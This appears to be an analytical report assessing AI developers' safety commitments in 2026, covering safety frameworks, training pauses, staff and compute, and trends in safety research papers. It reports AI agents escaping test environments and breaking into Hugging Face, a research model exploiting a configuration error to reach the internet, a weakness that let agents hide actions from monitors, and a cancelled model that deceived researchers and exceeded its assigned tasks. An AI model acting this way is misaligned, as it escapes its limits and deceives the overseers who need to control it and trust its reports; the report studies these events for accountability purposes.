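The framework's highest level was untested until August 2026, when OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The framework had committed the company to a pause (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI did pause internal work on Astra.

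On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were only hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for urgency.

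OpenAI introduced some new rules before it had rewritten the framework. A monitoring system now checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces during the most advanced training, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20% more computing power. The system is compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on every model at least as capable as one called Sol. This clearly tightens OpenAI's rules, but someone who compared only published versions of the framework would miss it.

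OpenAI went further in late September, stating in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those that nuclear operators make, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make the practice official. It seems not to have replaced the 2025 version by the end of November. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had identified the main test as whether the new framework makes the emergency measures permanent.

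OpenAI has released a model despite its Critical rating. On 5 November the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The same skills help defenders, and OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Whether restricting access prevents misuse depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers.

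### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company promised to pause deployment or development, or to add other precautions, if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The second version, from February 2025, tightened the framework by recommending security levels for each threshold. But in it the company also warned that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. This loosened the whole framework, for much the same reason that Anthropic gave a year later. A third version, from September 2025, tightened it again by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and requiring safety reviews before some large internal uses of advanced models.

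All three companies have therefore made some of their promises depend on what their competitors do. In July 2026 an expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which it called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The AI Safety Index

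That panel grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Four companies' grades had fallen since the previous edition, in December 2025, three had stayed the same, and only Meta's had risen. Mistral, a French developer, was new to the index.

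OpenAI narrowly fell from a C+ to a C, scoring 2.28 when a C+ required 2.3. Anthropic has received a C+ in every edition since summer 2025, so its overall grade does not reflect the loss of its pause pledge. Safety frameworks account for only four of the index's 37 indicators, and Anthropic still got the highest grade for them, a B-, since a company that weakens its most important promise can still rank above competitors that never made one.

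The index's criteria have changed slightly between editions. The summer 2025 edition, which Hardin (2025) announced, graded seven companies in six areas. Later editions have kept those areas, but the number of indicators has grown from 33 to 37. The evidence has changed too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time that winter. A company can improve its grade by starting to answer questions, without changing what it does. The index is therefore better for comparing companies within one edition than for tracking small changes over time. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades concern how companies govern themselves, not how safely their models behave.

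### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company scored one point for an indicator if it had published sufficient evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024, and zero otherwise.

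The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Describing security measures in detail could help an attacker. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while OpenAI had signed 17 months before it. Some signatories, such as the software company Salesforce, had less reason to protect model weights because developing models wasn't their main business. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public evidence can't show how companies would have behaved without the commitments. Their study measures how much outsiders could verify at one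 date, so it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new promises on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

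The auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, for which the White House created no way to check compliance. How much it improves on them will depend on whether the promises are precise enough for an auditor to test and whether the public can see the results, both of which Wang and colleagues recommend. The accord does not restore the pledge to stop regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark for which Calvin criticizes the company.

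## Do AI developers put people, money and release dates behind safety?

AI developers made several sacrifices for safety in the second half of 2026. In the previous two years, most of the best-documented changes had reduced support for safety, especially at OpenAI. Sacrifices are better evidence of commitment than a written framework, but most of these followed embarrassing incidents, and several ended within weeks.

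### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly created teams for long-term safety and then broken them up. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than humans. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company. In 2026 OpenAI disbanded a later group, Mission Alignment, according to *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* in Tom's Guide.

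On 11 July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. Hugging Face had not yet disclosed the break-in, so public criticism of it can't have prompted the merger.

OpenAI disputes the most serious claim about its reorganisations. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and that senior members had moved to other teams. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts could describe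 the same arrangement, in which the specialists continue their work but no longer form one central team.

Closing a safety team doesn't always make a company less careful. Tom's Guide explains that safety researchers who work alongside engineers can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. But a separate team can push back against people whose job is to make the model more capable. The important thing is that someone can still stop a release for safety reasons. That was still possible at OpenAI less than three months after the merger, when the company cancelled a model because of how it behaved in tests.

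Figures on staff turnover are scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff focused on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was a critic of the company, and his count would exclude people who worked on the safety of existing products.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied punishing them for raising concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation, and that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with the group. Losing three people hardly affects headcount, but the firings could matter far more if other employees now avoid outside investigators.

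### How many people work on AI safety

About 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from about 300 to 600, and staff working on policy, governance research or campaigning grew from about 100 to 500. These totals come from lists of organisations known for safety work, with an estimate of the relevant staff at each. The 2025 lists contain 70 technical entries and 45 others.

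This method misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and the lists include few Chinese groups. Other errors inflate the count. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The lists also credit a Cambridge research centre with 25 staff, though someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the risks of highly advanced AI.

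The number of non-technical staff probably grew less than fivefold. In the 2025 data, it rises in a roughly straight line from 2010, which suggests that well over 100 people already did this work in 2022 and that the earlier estimate left out many of them. In the same data, the number of technical staff grows by about 21% a year.

Anthropic has grown much faster than that. In its IPO prospectus, it reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025. These figures imply very roughly 5,000 employees, up from 2,000. If Anthropic's safety staff had grown by only 21% over that year, their share of the company would have halved.

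There is some evidence that safety teams grew faster. In November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The latest transfer alone is larger than the combined technical safety staff of four companies on the 2025 list, which credits Anthropic with 40 people, Google DeepMind with 30, OpenAI with 15 and Meta with five.

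The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because the 2025 figures are an outsider's estimates and mostly cover safety research, while many of the transferred staff may work on ordinary computer security. If the two transfers total about 150 people, that is around 3% of the company. The percentage of technical staff would be higher. Moving a senior engineer is also a bigger sacrifice than hiring a new one, because another project loses someone who knows it well.

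### Computing power

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem its Superalignment team was working on, to be used over the next four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added capacity. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity at the time and doubled it every year, the promised 20 units would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

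Even so, the team apparently never got its share. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. The team lasted less than one of the four years the promise covered, so OpenAI could have intended to provide most of the computing power later. But after it dissolved the team, outsiders had no obvious way to check whether it was keeping the promise.

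OpenAI now uses computing power for safety in a different way, through the monitoring system it introduced after the Hugging Face incident. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the training it monitors, not to the company's total. That amount grows as training grows, whereas the Superalignment pledge would have become less important over time. However, monitoring helps to catch models that misbehave, while Superalignment was supposed to find out how to build models that behave well.

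It is hard to tell from developers' accounts what share of their overall spending goes to safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This total doesn't separate safety from other uses, and any split would be partly arbitrary, since the same training can make a model more useful to customers and less likely to deceive them. A developer could more easily report what it spends on monitoring, or how much computing power its alignment researchers use for experiments.

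### Time for testing

Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI also spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing.

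OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. This could explain part of the change, since a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. A small update to a model also needs less testing than a new model. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that people have already thought of, so they are a poor replacement for the two months of testing it took to discover GPT-4's less obvious abilities.

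By 2026, OpenAI's release schedule left little time for long tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, released two more models that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. To test GPT-6.1 for several months before its planned release, testers would have had to start on an unfinished version before GPT-6 was out.

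Time before release is also becoming a less useful measure of caution. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, so delaying release longer would not have stopped them. For the same reason, Amodei now proposes that companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally.

### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

These are the main occasions in the second half of 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic gave up time for safety:

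| Developer and date | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Over |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Training pause over |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Over, but with new limits on internet access |
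| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Still in force |

Anthropic paused some AI training in August after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The pause was therefore either a sign that the guardrails had failed or a precaution beyond what Anthropic thought they required.

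OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

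Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs had worked. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI keeps its models off the internet during training, they can't practise on live websites, which may eventually set the company back more than the 11-day pause did.

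OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. GPT-6.1 was due in October and its replacement came out on 17 November, so the cancellation delayed OpenAI's next Astra model by two and a half to seven weeks. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". Businesses wouldn't want to buy such a model, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. Publishing both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or only delayed the release.

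Meta also delayed one of its Muse models. In September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns but suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Without the planned release date, it is hard to judge how much Meta gave up by delaying.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is the longest of these measures with a known length, and it affects *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model. The company decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by then, WPXI reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over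 safety concerns*. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would halve its lead.

The financial cost is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $16.3 billion in the first six. It therefore took in about $16.7 billion in the third quarter, or $7.7 billion every six weeks. The delay should cost far less than that, because customers will keep paying for existing models. Anthropic loses only the extra revenue a new model would have earned in those weeks, plus any customers who switch to a rival. It may recover part of this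 loss by using the idle chips to serve customers or improve its current models.

Investors showed no sign of alarm when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise could have had other causes, and some investors may already have known about the delay. In October, the company had disclosed in its share-sale documents that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This was probably the same delay. Anthropic also warned in the documents that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

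### Growing commitment or damage control?

Most of what AI developers did in 2026 is consistent with damage control. The August and September pauses all followed incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, and a developer that lets this continue risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It also resumed the tests in July, before the Hugging Face break-in became public, despite earlier warning signs. This supports the same interpretation, though the managers responsible did not know the full extent of those signs.

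The September pause is harder to dismiss. OpenAI stopped training on the day of the incident, several days before the public learned of it, even though the model had gained only limited internet access. The company was already under scrutiny and may have feared worse publicity if it had carried on. But it reacted much faster to this small incident than it had to the warning signs of a large one in the early summer.

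Damage control can still show commitment, because commitment depends on what a company gives up, whatever its motive. The motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do next. If OpenAI paused because it feared bad publicity, it may not pause again once journalists lose interest. Its caution should last longer if its managers have become more worried about their models.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of a lasting change, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the share-sale documents that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The conclusion that it wouldn't slow down on its own now looks too strong, because the delay didn't depend on rivals doing the same.

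But the delay also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Its model weights are among its most valuable assets, and a company that cared only about profit would still want to protect them from theft. The alignment work is harder to explain by profit alone, but customers also prefer a model that does what they ask. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that circumstances can compel its choices in ways that aren't obvious.

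A pause would be better evidence if the developer had no scandal to contain and a strong commercial reason to continue. Anthropic may be in that position in January. If it still falls short of its own standard and extends its delay while OpenAI releases another model, damage control would be a poor explanation. If it starts pretraining on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it became safer or lost patience unless they know what the standard was and whether anyone independent checked that Anthropic had met it.

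The staff transfers will take longer to judge, because Anthropic could move a hundred engineers back to product work within a few months. Unlike the transfer, their return might never make the news. A yearly count of safety staff and technical staff, using the same definitions each time, would show whether the change had lasted.

Comparing how a developer responds to public and undisclosed incidents would also help, but only someone inside the company can see both. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. If the evaluators can publish what they find, they could report whether a dangerous test result leads to a pause even when the public doesn't know about the result.

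## Is safety a shrinking share of AI research papers?

Safety is a growing share of the papers at leading AI conferences, according to all three counts that cover several years. Their estimates of how fast it has grown vary widely, mostly because their definitions of safety differ. AI developers' publications are harder to interpret because a company that publishes fewer papers may be doing just as much research.

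### Growth at the leading conferences

AI researchers present most of their important results at conferences rather than in journals. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at three of the largest conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and at the main conferences on language technology. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%.

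These figures imply that the total number of papers grew by a factor of about 2.5, from about 6,700 (600 ÷ 0.09) to about 16,700 (2,000 ÷ 0.12), while the number of safety papers grew by a factor of about 3.3. The inputs are rounded, and Chalkidis and Søgaard elsewhere put the 2025 total at 18,000, but the reported share still rose by about a third, from 9% to 12%.

Safety research has grown more slowly than research on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Papers on generative AI grew tenfold over the same period, from about 900 to 9,000. There were two safety papers for every three on generative AI in 2022, but only two for every nine in 2025. If most of the danger comes from generative AI, safety research is not keeping up with the work it is supposed to make safe. The comparison exaggerates the problem, though, because many of the safety papers in 2022 were about other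 kinds of AI.

Chalkidis and Søgaard define safety broadly. They searched for words such as "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", as well as terms for particular problems, including hate speech and false information. Most of the papers they found on particular problems were about factual errors, misinformation or discrimination, and far fewer were about malicious use. They also had too many results to check by hand, and checking can exclude many papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected 2,783 possible safety papers, mainly by keyword, and kept only 383 after reading them. Some of the rejected papers did concern safety but applied to a single narrow use. False hits would inflate Chalkidis and Søgaard's 9% and 12%, but they would create a false trend only if their frequency changed over time.

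*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a much narrower definition and found much faster growth. A paper counted as safety research only if one of its main aims was to align, interpret or secure highly capable AI against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. AI models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Share |
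|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Papers on ethical issues in AI, such as discrimination and privacy, stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The number of safety papers more than tripled in 2024, the year Axios declared that the doomers had lost. Because publication takes time, many of these projects probably began in 2023, when the alarm that followed ChatGPT peaked. The data end in 2025, before the Hugging Face incident.

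The share grew about thirteenfold in five years, but that multiple depends on a very small starting share. Silva and Oduro's models first selected possible safety papers and then discarded those in which safety was only a side issue. Without the second step, the share would be 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year and would have risen about fourfold, from roughly 2% to 8%. A different AI model agreed with 85% of the decisions in the second step, but much of that agreement could have been chance. The rise of about six percentage points is therefore more reliable than the multiple.

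Part of the rise may also come from a change in what researchers study. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, work on making a model resist deliberate attacks counts as safety if the model is a chatbot, but not if it only recognises images. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would be counted as doing safety research only in 2025, even if her concern about AI hadn't changed. This can't explain most of the growth. Even if all 549 papers on attacks and defences in the collection dated from 2025 and were excluded from the safety count, safety would still make up 3.6% of that year's papers, seven times its share in 2020.

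Silva and Oduro set out to argue that AI safety has come to dominate the field while neglecting harm to Black people, and rapid growth supports that argument. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a separate count covering NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, also found rapid growth. Safety's share rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, and grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024. The share was similar at all three conferences, so one unusual conference can't explain the rise. The conferences also didn't become much easier to get into, since they accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout.

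### Why the counts differ

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then an AI model to find 2,874 papers purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Pure safety papers were 2.8% of the total, close to the 3.1% in Silva and Oduro's data for the same years.

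However, the two studies mostly counted different papers. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes work on making any AI system reliable, such as an image classifier that still works on blurry photographs. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels on papers in both collections. Excluding papers on explaining AI decisions, only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety also met Silva and Oduro's definition. The labels for ethics papers matched 81% of the time. Comparing one study's figure for 2021 with the other's for 2025 would therefore mainly show the difference between their definitions.

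Outside the leading conferences, safety is a smaller part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, tracks AI articles with English titles and abstracts from all kinds of publications. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. The number per year roughly quadrupled (a 312% increase), but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

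| Study | Papers covered | What counted as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and language conferences | Almost any harm, including misinformation and bias | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | Alignment, understanding and security of highly capable AI | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Includes interpretability, alignment training and resistance to attack | Share up more than 25 times, 2019–2026 |
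| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | Includes general reliability and explanation | 2.8% over 2020–2025 |
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts | A broad category, estimated by a model | About 2% over 2018–2023 |

Growth in safety research also varies by country. ETO's *AI safety* shows that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese organisations to 6,772. American output grew by 66% over that period and Chinese output by 365%. If American AI research as a whole grew by more than 66%, safety's share of it fell.

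The number of safety papers can grow without a proportional increase in committed specialists. Of the 9,634 people in Roytburg and Miller's collection who had written only about safety, 1,233 (13%) had written more than one paper. Some of the others were newcomers who may write more, but many may have contributed to a single project and moved on.

### What safety papers are about

The typical safety paper has changed since 2020. Silva and Oduro's largest group that year was *interpretability and understanding*, research on what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Another was *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act. By 2025, most safety papers belonged to groups that attack models, defend them or restrict what they do:

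- *robustness and defence*, which includes trying to make a model misbehave and making it better at resisting such attempts;
- *capability control*, which in practice mostly means training a model to behave as its developers intend;
- *threat modelling*, which covers tests for harmful behaviour and the safeguards against it.

| Group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 papers (55.9%) | About 417 papers (32.5%) |
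| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | About 8 papers (0.6%) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 papers (18%) | About 770 papers (60%) |

The percentages for 2020 are imprecise because each paper accounts for three percentage points. Interpretability research grew even though its share of safety papers fell. The number of interpretability papers increased about 22-fold, and their share of all AI papers rose from about 0.3% to 2%.

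Agent foundations did shrink as a share of papers. It had about as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. This may partly reflect where theorists publish, since conference counts leave out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe as central places for discussing AI safety.

The move towards attacks and defences fits the arrival of chatbots that anyone can test. In 2020, researchers who worried about highly capable AI had few systems to experiment on, so theory was a natural choice. By 2025, they could find a flaw in a widely used product within weeks. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest, mainly from their own impressions, that researchers favour problems that are easy to identify and likely to produce quick results. They also think that universities increasingly follow the AI industry's agenda. Under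 either explanation, the number of safety papers could grow without anyone becoming more worried, especially since companies need their models to behave well in order to sell them.

Very few papers deal mainly with the dangers that dominate public warnings. Across all six years, Silva and Oduro found 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that might work against their developers and one on biological risks. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the total. There is more relevant research than this, because Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic, and an interpretability paper, for example, may also have been written to help detect deception. They also excluded preprints (papers posted online before peer review), workshops and company reports. Still, two is strikingly few papers mainly about control, given that OpenAI's agents escaped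 their test environment the following summer.

Abstracts often don't give the reason for the research. In Silva and Oduro's data, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind.

### Companies that publish less

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. To avoid counting joint work twice, the study split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper by two OpenAI researchers and two outsiders counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

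On this measure, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers (about 17%) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,578 (12%). These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether either share was rising.

The companies' higher share doesn't prove that they care more about safety, because they decide what to publish. If a company publishes 85 papers on better models and 15 on safety, safety's share is 15%. If it had kept 50 of the papers on better models secret, the share would have been 30% without any additional safety research.

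Companies may also withhold unflattering safety research. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to publish evidence that their products harm people, since it could be used against them in court. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks in real use, such as medical advice, persuasion or misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies published eight. Yet the companies have the best data on these harms, because they can see how people use their products.

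Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The company accounted for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, so its decisions strongly affect the total. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that DeepMind might be deliberately publishing less to protect its competitive position. They add that DeepMind, once purely a research laboratory, now also builds Google's Gemini products, which would leave its staff less time for papers.

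Some of the fall may not be real. OpenAlex, the database Strauss and colleagues used, had probably not yet recorded all the papers from 2024. The number of papers from Microsoft and three of the six universities also fell notably, though universities have much less reason than companies to keep research secret. In the same year, the number of papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences rose by 35%. OpenAlex also contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect those from the company's website. DeepMind's fall was the steepest, which suggests that something changed there, but the data cover all generative AI papers, so it is unclear whether its safety research shrank.

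Developers can also publish the same findings in other forms. Chalkidis and Søgaard list the main document that accompanied each major model. OpenAI described GPT-3.5 in a scientific article, GPT-4 in a technical report and GPT-5 in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic used preprints for its first Claude model and system cards from Claude 2 onwards. Google switched from technical reports to a system card with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Meta switched from preprints to a blog post with Llama 4. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek kept using technical reports and preprints.

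Neither Silva and Oduro nor Strauss and colleagues counted system cards, though Strauss and colleagues did include research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. A company that moved its safety results from papers to system cards would therefore seem to have cut back on safety research. Even if the company's commitment hadn't changed, the move could slow safety research elsewhere. A good paper explains a method in enough detail for outsiders to check it and use it on their own models, whereas a system card mainly reports how one model performed.

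### How often OpenAI mentions safety

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and related words such as "safety" appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. Mentions of "risk" rose almost as fast, from 45 to 386. Words related to "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year.

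In the first seven months of 2025, "safe" and related words appeared 322 times in OpenAI's articles. At that pace, the total for the full year would have been about 550, a fifth fewer than in 2024 but far more than in 2022. These are raw totals, so they also depend on how many articles OpenAI published and how long they were. If it published three times as much text in 2023 as in 2022, mentions would have tripled even if its emphasis on safety had not changed.

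The growth doesn't seem to come from more articles about safety. OpenAI labelled 13 news articles "Safety" in 2023 and ten in 2024, while mentions of the word and related words nearly doubled. Either those ten articles were much longer or the word had spread to articles on other subjects. Its meaning had also broadened. In the early years it appeared in phrases about research problems, but later it was often part of the name of a committee or a routine test. Mentions of "alignment", a more technical term, fell from 57 in 2022 to 40 in 2024.

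Word counts can mislead when a term has two meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, but most of those mentions referred to the rule by which a reinforcement learning system chooses its next action. The high count therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was once preoccupied with regulation.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to improve a company's reputation without limiting what it does. Their figures show that OpenAI talks a great deal about safety and hardly at all about ethics. But they did not measure whether OpenAI's conduct falls short of what it says, and they leave that comparison to future research.

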